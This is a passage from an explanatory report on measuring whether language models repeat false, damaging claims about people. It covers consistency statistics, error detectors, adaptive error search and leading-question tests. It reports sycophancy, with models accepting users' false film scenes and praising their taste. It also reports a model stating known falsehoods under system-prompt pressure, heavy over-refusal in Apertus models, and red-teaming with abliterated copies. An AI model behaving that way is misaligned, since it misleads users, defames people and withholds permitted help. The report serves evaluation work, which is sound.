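Tan and colleagues measured how badly it fails. They recorded each model's answer at temperature 0 and had a judge model compare it with the reference answer. If the model's answer was wrong, they drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. Another program then checked whether the answers in each pair entailed each other. "She has a fraud conviction" and "A court found her guilty of fraud" do. "She has a criminal record" follows from both but doesn't entail either, so it would count as a different answer. An error is self-consistent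 only if all 16 answers are equivalent.

This definition is strict. If a model makes a claim in 95% of conversations, the chance that the claim appears in all 15 samples is $0.95^{15}$, or 46%. If the model makes it in 80% of conversations, the chance is under 4%. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues call inconsistent would therefore appear in most conversations.

Answers agree more at low temperatures. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports how often confident errors recurred across ten samples. At temperatures up to 0.5, 82% to 86% of answers repeated the same wrong name. At 0.7, 68% of a Mistral model's answers and 72% of a Qwen model's did so, and the right name appeared in fewer than 7.1% of answers. At 1.0, the wrong name recurred less often, but the answers became incoherent instead of correct.

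Tan and colleagues compared nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. An error from a larger model is therefore more likely to be stable.

They also tested four kinds of error detector:

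- Token probability: the average probability that the model gave to the words of its answer.
- P(True): the probability that the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true.
- Semantic entropy, with ten samples.
- A probe: a small classifier that learns to recognize errors from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an answer.

The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions. Each score is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

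| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe | 0.79 | 0.92 |

On self-consistent errors, semantic entropy falls from second best of the four methods to worse than chance. This follows largely from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected errors on which samples agree, while some correct answers vary a little and so have higher entropy. The lower scores of the other three methods are more informative because none of them relies on repeated sampling. Even the probe, which has access to the network's internals, distinguishes self-consistent errors from correct answers less accurately than it does other errors.

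### Confident errors and attempts to remove them

Xu and colleagues use confidence instead of repetition to identify delusions. They count an error as a delusion if the model's confidence in it is above its average confidence in its correct answers. They measured confidence in five ways on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The table shows what share of each model's errors were delusions.

| Measure of confidence | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
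|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 20.8% | 23.4% | 25.5% | 32.2% |
| Agreement between samples | 32.1% | 41.9% | 20.1% | 53.2% |
| P(True) | 48.6% | 71.9% | 35.3% | 77.8% |
| Percentage stated with the answer | 77.8% | 29.8% | 62.0% | 38.8% |
| Percentage stated afterwards | 76.7% | 28.1% | 69.1% | 67.9% |

Of the five measures, agreement between samples comes closest to measuring persistence. A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute. Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence was high for more than three quarters of its errors, but its samples agreed strongly on only a third of them.

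Delusions were also harder to remove than other errors. When prompted to refuse if it had the slightest doubt, Llama 3.1 8B refused 40% of the questions it had answered with delusions and 70% of those it had answered with other errors. Xu and colleagues then trained it on examples, half of which had "I don't know" as the answer. Those rates rose to 73% and 91%, but the model now refused 57% of all questions, although only 29% of its original answers had been wrong.

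They also showed models their earlier answers and asked them to correct any mistakes or reply "I insist". The models insisted more often on delusions than on other errors. This is partly to be expected, because delusions are defined as errors made with high confidence. But it matters because users often check a surprising claim by asking the chatbot whether it is sure. If the accountant's prospective employer does this, the model may well confirm that the accountant was convicted.

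### What model size changes

Xu and colleagues report fewer delusions overall in their larger Qwen model, while Tan and colleagues report stable or rising numbers. Counting delusions by agreement between samples, as a share of all questions, removes most of this apparent conflict.

| Share of all TriviaQA questions | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions (by agreement) | 12.8% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 9.2% |
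| Other errors | 27.0% | 14.3% | 23.0% | 8.2% |

As model size increases, errors other than delusions fall by about half in the Qwen family and by nearly two thirds in the Llama family. Delusions fall only slightly in one family and rise in the other. Both papers therefore suggest that increasing model size mostly reduces unstable errors.

The match isn't exact. Tan and colleagues require every sample to agree, whereas Xu and colleagues set a threshold based on how confident each model is in its correct answers. The two Llama models are also different versions. If confidence is measured by the percentage the model states with its answer, delusions in the Qwen models drop from 31.0% of all questions to 7.4% as the models get larger, so size appears to help a great deal.

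### Newer models

The models in both papers date from 2023 and 2024. Later studies have found similar patterns in newer models, but those studies used mathematics and science exams, not facts about people.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models that can answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The parameters are the same in both modes, so a difference in the answers must come from the reasoning. Althoubi drew eight answers to each question and calculated how often two wrong answers matched. If $n$ answers are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the chance that two random wrong answers match is

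$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Reasoning raised the average of $C$ in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five tests). For the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The effect remained when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning.

Reasoning also made errors rarer, reducing the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right from 37% to 14% on average. A model that reasons may therefore make fewer false claims but repeat the remaining ones more consistently. It is unclear whether this applies to the accountant, because a model can't deduce where somebody works the way it can work out the answer to a mathematics problem.

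*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The participants wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1. On difficult science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, so many of these errors did not depend on one person's prompt.

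Some of this agreement came from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content as before on only 56% of the questions. GPT-4.1 tended to avoid option D, and a bias like that can make a model look consistent even when it has no settled answer. Open questions about a person don't have this problem because they have no options to choose from.

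*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found in a medical case study that more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even among models with similar benchmark scores.

### Asking a second model

If stable errors differ between models, a second model may catch them. Tan and colleagues built a detector on this idea, after finding that Llama 3.1 70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Their cross-model probe works like this:

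1. The first model answers a question, and a probe uses its activations to calculate an error score, $s_M$.
2. A second model, the verifier, processes the question and the first model's answer. A separate probe uses the verifier's activations to calculate another score, $s_V$.
3. The detector combines them as $(1-\lambda)s_M + \lambda s_V$. Tan and colleagues chose the weight $\lambda$ that worked best on a separate set of questions.

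For Llama 3.1 8B, adding a verifier raised the score on self-consistent science errors from 0.79 to 0.87. With probes trained on trivia instead of science, the score rose from 0.73 to 0.83. The second result is probably more relevant to checking claims about accountants, because there is no large collection of true and false answers about accountants to train on.

Large verifiers from another model family helped most. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on Qwen itself scored 0.825, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874, and the two together scored 0.879. Since the verifier does nearly as well alone, testers could use an open model to check answers from a chatbot whose activations only its developer can access. This would work only if the verifier had learned something relevant, and few models will have learned much about obscure people such as a local accountant.

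A simpler approach is to ask other models the same question and keep an answer only if they agree. Xu and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B and three other models.

| Other models that had to agree | Right answers kept | Delusions kept | Other errors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 69.3% | 7.3% | 21.5% |
| at least one | 58.8% | 4.3% | 7.6% |
| at least two | 47.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| all three | 31.1% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

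The percentages are shares of all questions. Requiring all three to agree removes most errors, including most delusions, but also more than half of the correct answers. The loss would be worse for little-known people. If only one model has learned where the accountant works, requiring agreement will remove her true employer along with the invented conviction.

Different models can also give the same wrong answer. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with each of three Claude models on science questions that both models in the pair got wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on 10 of 15 questions, Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14, and Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. Chance would produce 27% to 38% agreement, given how often each model chose each letter. The result for Opus could still be a coincidence.

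These shares are not directly comparable with the much lower 9.6%. Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each had only three wrong options. Tan and colleagues counted all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly. Some of Ding's shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, since on one question all four models chose D and the key lists B.

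If two developers' models both report the accountant's conviction, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that it is real.

### Rewording the question

Repeating a prompt can't show whether the model's claim depends on the prompt's wording. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) found that a model's overall accuracy can stay nearly the same while many of its individual answers change. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct each got about 35% of a set of medical questions right, and reordering the answer options hardly changed their scores. But it changed Llama 2's answer on 61% of the questions and Llama 3's on 31%.

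The study counts an answer as prompt-agnostic if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt give the same answer at least 80% of the time. On questions about popular myths, most errors were prompt-agnostic. On the medical questions, many more errors varied with the prompt. This makes sense if models pick up myths from text that repeats them but guess when they don't know a medical fact. The study used older models and multiple-choice questions, so the percentages may not apply to a conversation about a person.

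Ganesh and colleagues also tested four simple detectors, including a version of SelfCheckGPT, on 16 models. In most cases, the detectors' scores separated stable answers from unstable ones more clearly than right answers from wrong ones, but SelfCheckGPT did the reverse on one of the three main test sets.

When the software searches for documents before answering, rewording a question can also change which documents it finds. Ganesh and colleagues found that adding a search step reduced errors overall but made many previously stable errors depend on the wording. The false claim of a lawsuit against Wolf River Electric persisted across five wordings, although its details changed.

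In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took each open question that a model got wrong, tried 30 rewordings, several instructions and five sampling settings, and recorded whether any combination led to the right answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with and without an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know". The shares below are for ten rewordings.

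| Type of error | Without "I don't know" | With "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Some version of the question gets the right answer | 62% | 64% |
| Never right, and never expresses doubt | 36% | 4% |
| Never right, but sometimes expresses doubt | 2% | 32% |

Kim and colleagues call the second type confabulation, which is nearly the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word. Neither of the first two types is the same as a persistent false claim. An error can belong to the second type even if the model gives a different wrong answer each time. In the first type, some rewordings get the right answer, but for the typical question only 13% did for Llama and 17% for Gemma. If the remaining answers all named the same wrong person, most users would still see the same false claim.

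The drop from 36% to 4% is also less reassuring than it looks, because a single expression of doubt, in any version of the question, moves an error from the second type to the third. Ordinary users rarely tell a chatbot that it may say "I don't know", so they may still get the false claim nearly every time. On average, the seven uncertainty-based detection methods missed half of the few errors that remained in the second type, though their results varied widely.

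Using about ten rewordings classified the questions nearly as well as using all 30, which is the most useful result for planning a test. The classification also depended little on the sampling settings. Llama's answers matched word for word across settings only 34% of the time, but the classification matched 85% of the time.

A rewording must ask the same thing as the original. Annotators for *Hallucination-R1* (2026) accepted a rewording only if it didn't add, remove or change an important entity, relation or condition, or alter what the question was asking for. "Does she have any criminal convictions?" is a valid rewording of "Has a court ever found her guilty of a crime?" "What did she do to get convicted?" is not, because it assumes that she was convicted. "Who is she?" is neutral but asks something else, so it belongs in a different group of questions.

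Translations are harder to classify. In the repeated crawls about ancient Babylon, far fewer names matched across ten languages than across runs in one language. That result doesn't show how often a false claim about a person carries over into another language. Until somebody measures this, it seems safest to report each language's assertion rate separately.

### Questions about related facts

A stable answer can still change when other text in the conversation contradicts it. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. They then added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, and accuracy fell to 33.8%.

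To predict which answers would hold up, they asked about related facts. If the model had correctly named a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, for example, they also asked about his career. Their measure is called neighbour-consistency belief. If $\hat p(q)$ is the share of correct answers to question $q$, $q^*$ is the main question and $q_1, \dots, q_m$ are the related ones, then

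$$S = \hat p(q^*)\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat p(q_i)\right)^{1/m}$$

One badly answered related question lowers the score considerably. A model that always gets the main question right, but gets three related ones right 90%, 90% and 10% of the time, scores 0.43.

The experiment tested four models on facts that each model had answered correctly in every sample, and compared the highest-scoring 35% of these facts to the lowest-scoring 35%. With a smaller amount of misleading context from other agents, accuracy fell by 11–19% on the high-scoring facts and 23–29% on the low-scoring ones. The gap showed no clear trend with model size.

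The experiment covers only correct answers, but a tester could adapt it to false ones by counting how often the most common answer appears instead of the correct one. After the model produces the claim that the accountant was convicted, the tester would ask in new conversations which court convicted her, in what year, and what the sentence was. If the answers agree, the details may come from a real case against somebody else, which the tester can look for. If they vary, the conviction is probably a stable error and the details are made up, much as they were in Google's AI's allegations of misconduct against Robby Starbuck. The experiment did not test these interpretations, so they are only plausible.

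The result is also a reason not to read too much into a retraction. If the accountant tells a chatbot that she has no criminal conviction, it may apologize and agree with her. That changes the rest of her conversation but not the model's parameters, so the next person to ask may still get the false claim.

### How many samples and how many wordings

Suppose a claim appears in all 15 answers to one wording. If the assertion rate for that wording is $a$, the chance of this result is $a^{15}$. It is below 5% for any rate under

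$$0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.82$$

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is above about 0.82. The tester would need 29 matching answers out of 29 to raise this lower limit to 0.90, and 59 out of 59 to raise it to 0.95.

This calculation applies only to the wording tested. In an earlier example, the accountant's conviction appeared in 95% of answers about lawsuits but in only 2% of answers to "Who is this person?" A tester who asks the second question 15 times has a 74% chance of never seeing the conviction.

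It is therefore worth using some of the questions on other wordings. Suppose a tester can ask 60 questions in total and wants to estimate the average assertion rate over all the wordings that people might use. With $W$ randomly chosen wordings and $m$ answers to each, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{W} + \frac{\mu(1-\mu)-\sigma^2}{Wm}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rates for different wordings. If $\mu$ is 50% and $\sigma$ is 30 percentage points, the precision you get from 60 questions depends heavily on how you split them between new wordings and repeats.

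| Wordings | Answers to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 percentage points |
| 4 | 15 | 16 |
| 12 | 5 | 10 |
| 60 | 1 | 6 |

Asking 60 different wordings once each gives the best estimate of how often the model makes the claim on average. But it can't show whether a particular wording produces the claim every time or half the time, which somebody trying to find the cause would want to know. Twelve wordings with five answers each is a reasonable compromise.

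The 0.82 limit is also valid only if the tester chose the claim before drawing the 15 answers. Suppose a tester screens 1,000 claims that each have an assertion rate of 80%. About 35 of them will appear in all 15 answers by chance, and for those the 0.82 limit is too high. A tester who selects claims because they were repeated should therefore test them again with new answers.

### Testing one claim about the accountant

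These results suggest the following procedure for the fraud conviction.

1. Write down the claim as a triple, (the accountant, convicted of, fraud), and decide which variants count. A conviction for embezzlement might count, but a mere accusation should not.
2. Record the model version, reasoning setting and temperature. Use the settings that ordinary users get, with web search and memory off.
3. Write twelve prompts in three groups of four: general questions about who she is, questions about her career and reputation, and questions about legal trouble. The prompts within a group should be rewordings of one another. Each should include her town or firm to rule out namesakes, and none should mention fraud.
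4. Ask each prompt five times, always in a new conversation, and save all 60 answers. The answer that first revealed the claim doesn't count.
5. Mark each answer as asserting the claim, denying it, not mentioning it or refusing to answer. A judge model can do the first pass, but a person should check every answer marked as an assertion.
6. Ask the same questions about a few invented accountants and a few real ones with clean records. If the model reports fraud convictions for them too, the claim is probably its usual answer to questions about accountants and legal trouble.
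7. Repeat the test with search on, in any other language that people are likely to use, and after each model update. Report those results separately.

Here is a made-up result. The last column is a guess at how often people ask each kind of question.

| Group of prompts | Answers asserting the conviction | Assertion rate | Share of users' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who she is | 1 of 20 | 5% | 80% |
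| Career and reputation | 4 of 20 | 20% | 15% |
| Legal trouble | 19 of 20 | 95% | 5% |

The assertion rate is about 12% when weighted by what users ask. The tester should also report the three separate rates and look at the rate for each prompt. Four assertions about her career could mean that the model asserts the conviction most of the time in response to one prompt and never in response to the other three.

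The 60 answers would look the same if the accountant really had been to court and lost, so the tester needs outside evidence to show that the stable claim is false. The tester could ask the accountant, search court records where they are public, and check whether her professional body lists any disciplinary action. If her name turns up in a court case, the tester has to make sure the case doesn't involve someone else with the same name. If none of this settles the matter, the tester should report the claim as stable and unsupported, not as false.

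## Searching for errors on a limited budget

Sixty questions are affordable for one claim about one accountant. Somebody who wants to find the false claims about a million people and companies, with 20 relations for each, 5 wordings of each question and 10 answers to each wording, needs far more:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 20 \times 5 \times 10 = 1{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

Even these billion queries would cover only about 1% of the entities in Wikidata. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) paid $0.35 for GPT-4o-mini's answers to 20,000 multiple-choice questions and $48 for those of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning first. At those rates, a billion answers would cost between $17,500 and $2.4 million. Open answers would cost more because they are longer and a judge model has to read them all. A large developer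 could afford this, but most journalists and academics could not, and they would have to pay again for the next version of the model.

The simplest way to reduce the number of queries is to ask each question once and repeat only those with a suspicious answer. The first round takes 20 million queries. If 5% of the answers look suspicious, asking each of those questions 49 more times brings the total to 69 million, which is 93% fewer than asking every question 50 times. However, the first round has a 50% chance of missing a claim that the model makes half the time.

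Another saving comes from using the errors found so far to decide where to look next, which is called adaptive search.

### Stochastic error ascent

Song and colleagues' method, stochastic error ascent (SEA), searches an encyclopedia step by step for the parts where a model makes the most mistakes.

1. The knowledge base is English Wikipedia, with 7.1 million pages and 28.8 million "paragraphs", which are really sections of pages. An embedding model turns each page's title and summary into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
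2. The first batch consists of 40 random paragraphs, spread over 13 subject categories.
3. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each paragraph and rewords them, which makes 25 questions per paragraph. The tested model answers them without seeing the paragraph.
4. If the model gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the paragraph becomes a "source error". The program removes it from the pool, so that the search can't return to it.
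5. The program looks for pages that resemble the source errors, and then for similar paragraphs within those pages. It draws the next 40 paragraphs at random from the closest matches.
6. The program also tracks which paragraphs each source error led to. If the model's average error rate on them is below 50%, the program stops using that source error as a guide.
7. Steps 3 to 6 repeat until the budget runs out.

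To measure how similar two texts are, the program compares their lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. If a model fails on a section about one sculptor's exhibitions, the next batch will probably include sections about other artists' exhibitions.

The search stops only when the money runs out. A full run of 20 rounds covers 800 paragraphs, or about 0.003% of the knowledge base, so a finished search doesn't show how many errors remain.

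### How SEA compares with two other methods

Song and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, all released in 2024 or early 2025. Writing the 20,000 questions for a full run cost about $30 per model. They compared SEA with two earlier methods that have different aims.

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses one model, the "scientist", to generate tasks for another. The program saves finished tasks in an archive and discards new proposals that are too similar to old ones. With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 proposals produced 1,330 distinct tasks, including logic puzzles, programming and legal texts, for about $0.10 each. The method looks for surprising successes and failures of any kind, such as getting three arithmetic operations in a row wrong. It uses no encyclopedia, so the tasks can only cover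 facts that the scientist model has already learned.

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) is closer to SEA. It has a model propose five topics and write 50 questions about each from Wikipedia articles. Given the tested model's results, the first model then proposes five topics that should be harder. A run has eight rounds and costs about $15. AutoBencher keeps only topics whose Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views, which excludes nearly all private people.

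| Compared with | What the comparison counts | SEA's result | SEA's cost per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Capability Discovery | SEA's source errors against failed tasks | 40.7 times as many | 599 times lower |
| AutoBencher | error rates on 2,000 questions | 38% against 30%, or 26.7% more | 9 times lower |

The first comparison is not very informative, because a paragraph that a model knows little about differs from a failed logic puzzle. A method designed to find factual errors should find more of them than one that also tests programming. The cost figures are also hard to interpret. With equal spending, finding 40.7 times as many errors would make each one 40.7 times cheaper, not 599 times cheaper. The other method's runs therefore seem to have cost about 15 times as much.

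The comparison with AutoBencher is fairer, and SEA's advantage there is modest, though it varies between models. On DeepSeek-V3, the error rate was 42% with SEA and 26% with AutoBencher, a much larger gap than the average.

The best evidence for SEA comes from an experiment in which Song and colleagues replaced its retrieval step with random selection. The error rate then barely rose from round to round, whereas with retrieval it climbed quickly and levelled off. Searching for items similar to past failures therefore seems to help find new ones.

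### Ignorance and false belief

SEA may mostly find subjects that a model knows little about. The model can't abstain, so if it knows nothing about a paragraph and guesses among four options, it will get about three quarters of the questions wrong, well over the 50% threshold. The threshold applies to the paragraph as a whole and doesn't require the model to choose the same wrong answer when the program rewords a question.

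Song and colleagues turned five of GPT-4o's errors into open questions, and GPT-4o gave a false answer to all five. For example, it said that James B. Stump received his doctorate in 1998, when the correct year is 2000, and that work by the photographer Mimi Cherono Ng'ok was in the 2019 Whitney Biennial. Five questions are too few to estimate how often GPT-4o makes false claims like these about fairly obscure people.

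Another result raises doubts about the recorded errors. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions it had got wrong, along with the relevant text, and it answered only 28.6% correctly. They conclude that the model relied on its memory over the text. But 28.6% is close to the 25% expected from guessing, which is strange when the text should contain the answers. Some of the questions or stored answers may be faulty. Five students checked 1,000 random questions and found every answer in the source paragraph, but faulty questions would be more common among the recorded errors than in a random sample, so it would be better to check the errors themselves.

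### Exploiting weak spots and exploring new ones

An adaptive search has to divide its budget between exploiting known weak spots and exploring subjects it hasn't tried. Exploring alone is no better than random sampling, while exploiting alone might find 500 wrong exhibition venues without testing any claims about court cases.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, make this choice explicit. Their program has two kinds of move: "Macro" asks about a topic unlike those covered so far, and "Micro" varies an earlier question, for instance by swapping the person's name. To decide which earlier question $v$ to build on, the program computes

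$$\text{score}(v) = \hat p(v) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N(v)}}$$

Here $\hat p(v)$ is the share of errors among the questions derived from $v$, $N(v)$ is the number of those questions, and $N$ is the number derived from all the options under comparison. The first term favours options with a high share of errors, and the second favours options with few questions so far. The weight of the second term is set by $\beta$.

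Suppose a tester has asked 40 questions about architects and found 12 errors (30%), but has asked only 4 about accountants and found one (25%). With $\beta = 0.5$, architects score 0.45 and accountants 0.74, so the tester asks about an accountant next. If the error rate for accountants is still 25% after 40 questions about them, architects score 0.47 and accountants 0.42, and the tester returns to architects.

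With the feedback, the best model tested had an error rate of 48% on AutoBencher's science questions, compared with 14% without it.

None of these programs would work on the accountant without changes. SEA and AutoBencher start from Wikipedia, and ProbeLLM uses only questions with a verifiable answer. A tester could instead start from a professional register and provisionally count a claim as a failure if it is specific and damaging and recurs in a second conversation. The program would then test similar people, perhaps those in the same profession and town or those who share a name with somebody in the news. A person would still have to check which claims are false.

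### Why the errors found are not an error rate

Suppose a model makes false claims about 1% of 9,000 well-known people and 40% of 1,000 obscure ones, or 4.9% of people overall. An adaptive search will soon focus on the obscure people. If they make up 80% of its sample, it will find false claims about 32% of the people it tests. Reporting that figure as the overall rate would exaggerate the problem more than sixfold.

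The error rate depends on the search method as well as the model. Huang and colleagues ran three search methods on Llama 3.1 8B, starting from the same collection of academic questions, and found error rates of 46%, 67% and 86%. In *SEAM* (2026), which uses a similar method for models that interpret images, a second, revised attempt at each question raised the discovery rate from 14.9% to 24.3% on the same models.

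Results from adaptive searches are also a poor way to rank models, because each model gets different questions. When Song and colleagues tested models on each other's question sets, the set from DeepSeek-V3's search was harder for other models than the set from GPT-4o's. A model can therefore look worse because its search found harder questions.

A tester who wants an error rate as well as a list of errors should reserve part of the budget, perhaps 2,000 of 20,000 questions, for a random sample chosen independently of the search. The tester can also use the other 18,000 to estimate the rate by statistically correcting for biased sampling, but only if they know how likely the search was to choose each question.

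### Questions that presuppose a scandal

Red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a system fail, can get false accusations quickly by asking leading questions, such as "What sentence did the accountant receive for fraud?" This may produce far more false statements per query than "Who is she?", but the questioner has supplied the accusation.

Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, measured how easily models accept such suggestions about 1,000 popular films and 1,000 novels. Their method, HAUNT, has three steps:

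1. The model writes two true and two false statements about each film or novel.
2. It receives the four statements without their labels and marks each as true, false or "I don't know".
3. In a conversation about the film or novel, a user describes the model's own false statements as favourite scenes. A judge model decides whether the tested model plays along.

Another test used a vaguer suggestion. After some talk about a film, the user asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference" and then insisted that there was one. Only about 12% of the films mention Hitler. The table gives the results for films.

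| Model | Marked its own statements correctly | Accepted its own false scenes | Accepted a Hitler scene at once | Accepted it at once or when pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 93% | very few | 8% | 9% |
| Grok 4 | 97% | 11% | 34% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 13% | 46% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 59% | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 92% | 65% | 59% | 77% |

The first column leaves out "I don't know" answers. Gemini and DeepSeek could nearly always tell their own true and false statements apart, but they accepted most of the false ones when a user mentioned them fondly. They often praised the user's taste and explained why the scene was so powerful.

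GPT-5 resisted false scenes much better than the Hitler suggestion, possibly because a false scene often contradicts a plot the model has learned, whereas a passing reference to Hitler would fit into many films. An accusation against an obscure person is like the Hitler reference, because the model has no information that would rule it out. However, the models are from 2025, and a model that invents film scenes may be less likely to invent claims about real people.

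HAUNT has no answer key, so if a model changes its answer in the third step, Dutta and colleagues can't tell whether it adopted a false suggestion or corrected its own earlier mistake.

### The Apertus test on private people

Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, went through a test that is much closer to the accountant's case. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, describe it in their technical report on version 1.5, published in October. The scenario is a user who looks up a real private person and receives partly wrong, damaging information. The testers looked for two failures:

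- The model accepts or invents a lawsuit that never happened, after a prompt in two stages.
- It writes a biography with enough correct details to identify the person, but gets other parts of their life wrong.

Xu and colleagues tested in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian in Cyrillic script, which they included as an example of a language with little training text. Results varied a lot between languages and names. The models refused to write most of the biographies, and the rest had disclaimers or didn't match a real person closely enough to identify them. The models almost always rejected the false lawsuit, except in Serbian. The researchers acknowledge room for improvement, but they considered the models better than other common open ones and did not block the release.

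It is encouraging that a developer tests for this at all. But the description omits the wording of the prompts, the number of people and the number of refusals, so readers cannot calculate an assertion rate or repeat the test exactly. The Serbian result is a good reason to test in the languages a chatbot's users speak, even if the English answers look safe.

The refusals are also hard to interpret. During training, the smaller Apertus model's refusal rate on a set of mostly harmless but suspicious-sounding questions rose from 4% to 82%, and the larger model's rose from 3% to 68%. Xu and colleagues caution that refusing some of those questions is reasonable, so only the trend is meaningful. Still, a model that refuses so readily may decline to discuss an accountant without having any more accurate information about her. For dangerous topics such as weapons, the testers also used "abliterated"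 versions, copies altered so that they no longer refuse. Running the defamation test on those copies would show which false claims the models would make if they didn't refuse.

### What other developers disclose

OpenAI has used a test called PersonQA to ask models questions about people. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* reports hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, taken from OpenAI's 2025 system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests. These rates don't distinguish a wrong birthplace from an invented conviction. OpenAI also reported that on another test, SimpleQA, the small reasoning version of GPT-5 abstained on 52% of the questions and o4-mini on 1%, as Kalai and colleagues mention in a summary of their work.

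Anthropic tests how its models respond to false premises and pressure, as well as whether they make factual errors. According to its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) tells it to state something it knows to be false, it complies more often if it judges the harm to be low. This finding may not apply to a false claim that someone was convicted of fraud, since the harm would not be low. Without web search, the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers.

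None of these figures measures how often models falsely accuse private people. A benchmark category called "defamation" may not measure this either. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of content filters, that category covers users who want help defaming somebody, for example by writing an exposé of a local business owner from anonymous tips. In the accountant's case, the model itself makes the accusation when a user only wants information.

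### Whether the claim is the model's own

False answers to leading questions are arguably worth counting, because users do ask such questions. An employer who has heard a rumour might ask a chatbot about it, and a chatbot that confirms the rumour does harm. But if the model would confirm a fraud conviction for any name, its answer is evidence that it is suggestible, not that it has stored a false belief about the person named.

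When a model agrees with a leading question that accuses a real accountant of a crime, a neutral question in a fresh conversation can usually show whether the model holds that belief or was only following the question's wording. The neutral question should address the same subject without assuming an answer, such as "Does she have any criminal convictions?" The tester should also ask both questions about invented accountants.

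In these made-up results, each figure is the number of answers out of 20 that assert a conviction.

| Accountant, leading | Accountant, neutral | Invented people, leading | Invented people, neutral | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 | 17 | 0 | the model is suggestible |
| 19 | 15 | 17 | 0 | a persistent claim about her |
| 18 | 1 | 2 | 0 | an association with her that neutral questions rarely bring out |

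In the last row, the leading question produces the claim about her but not about invented people, so the model has probably linked her name to something. The tester should try more neutral wordings before deciding. If the conviction still appears only when the question assumes it, the claim doesn't meet the definition of a persistent false claim.

HAUNT's second step is a neutral check of this kind, since it asks the model to judge a statement that no user has endorsed. In that step, models marked as false most of the false scenes they later accepted in conversation. By this standard, the models were being agreeable and did not believe the scenes existed.

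Leading questions are still useful for choosing which people to ask more about. A tester could ask the model a leading question about each person on a register, keep the names for which it gives details that it doesn't give for invented people, and use the remaining queries to ask neutral questions about the people kept. This would miss anyone for whom the model refuses to answer a leading question but readily answers a neutral one.

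## Experiments that plant false facts and trace where errors come from

Researchers can plant a false claim in a model by training it on documents that repeat the claim, whereas a leading question only puts the claim into a single conversation. They then know which false claim the model learned and where it came from. Nobody knows the source of the false claim about the accountant's fraud conviction. Researchers can also change one thing about the documents, train again and compare the results. They can score a search method by counting how many of the planted claims it finds.

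### How to plant a false fact

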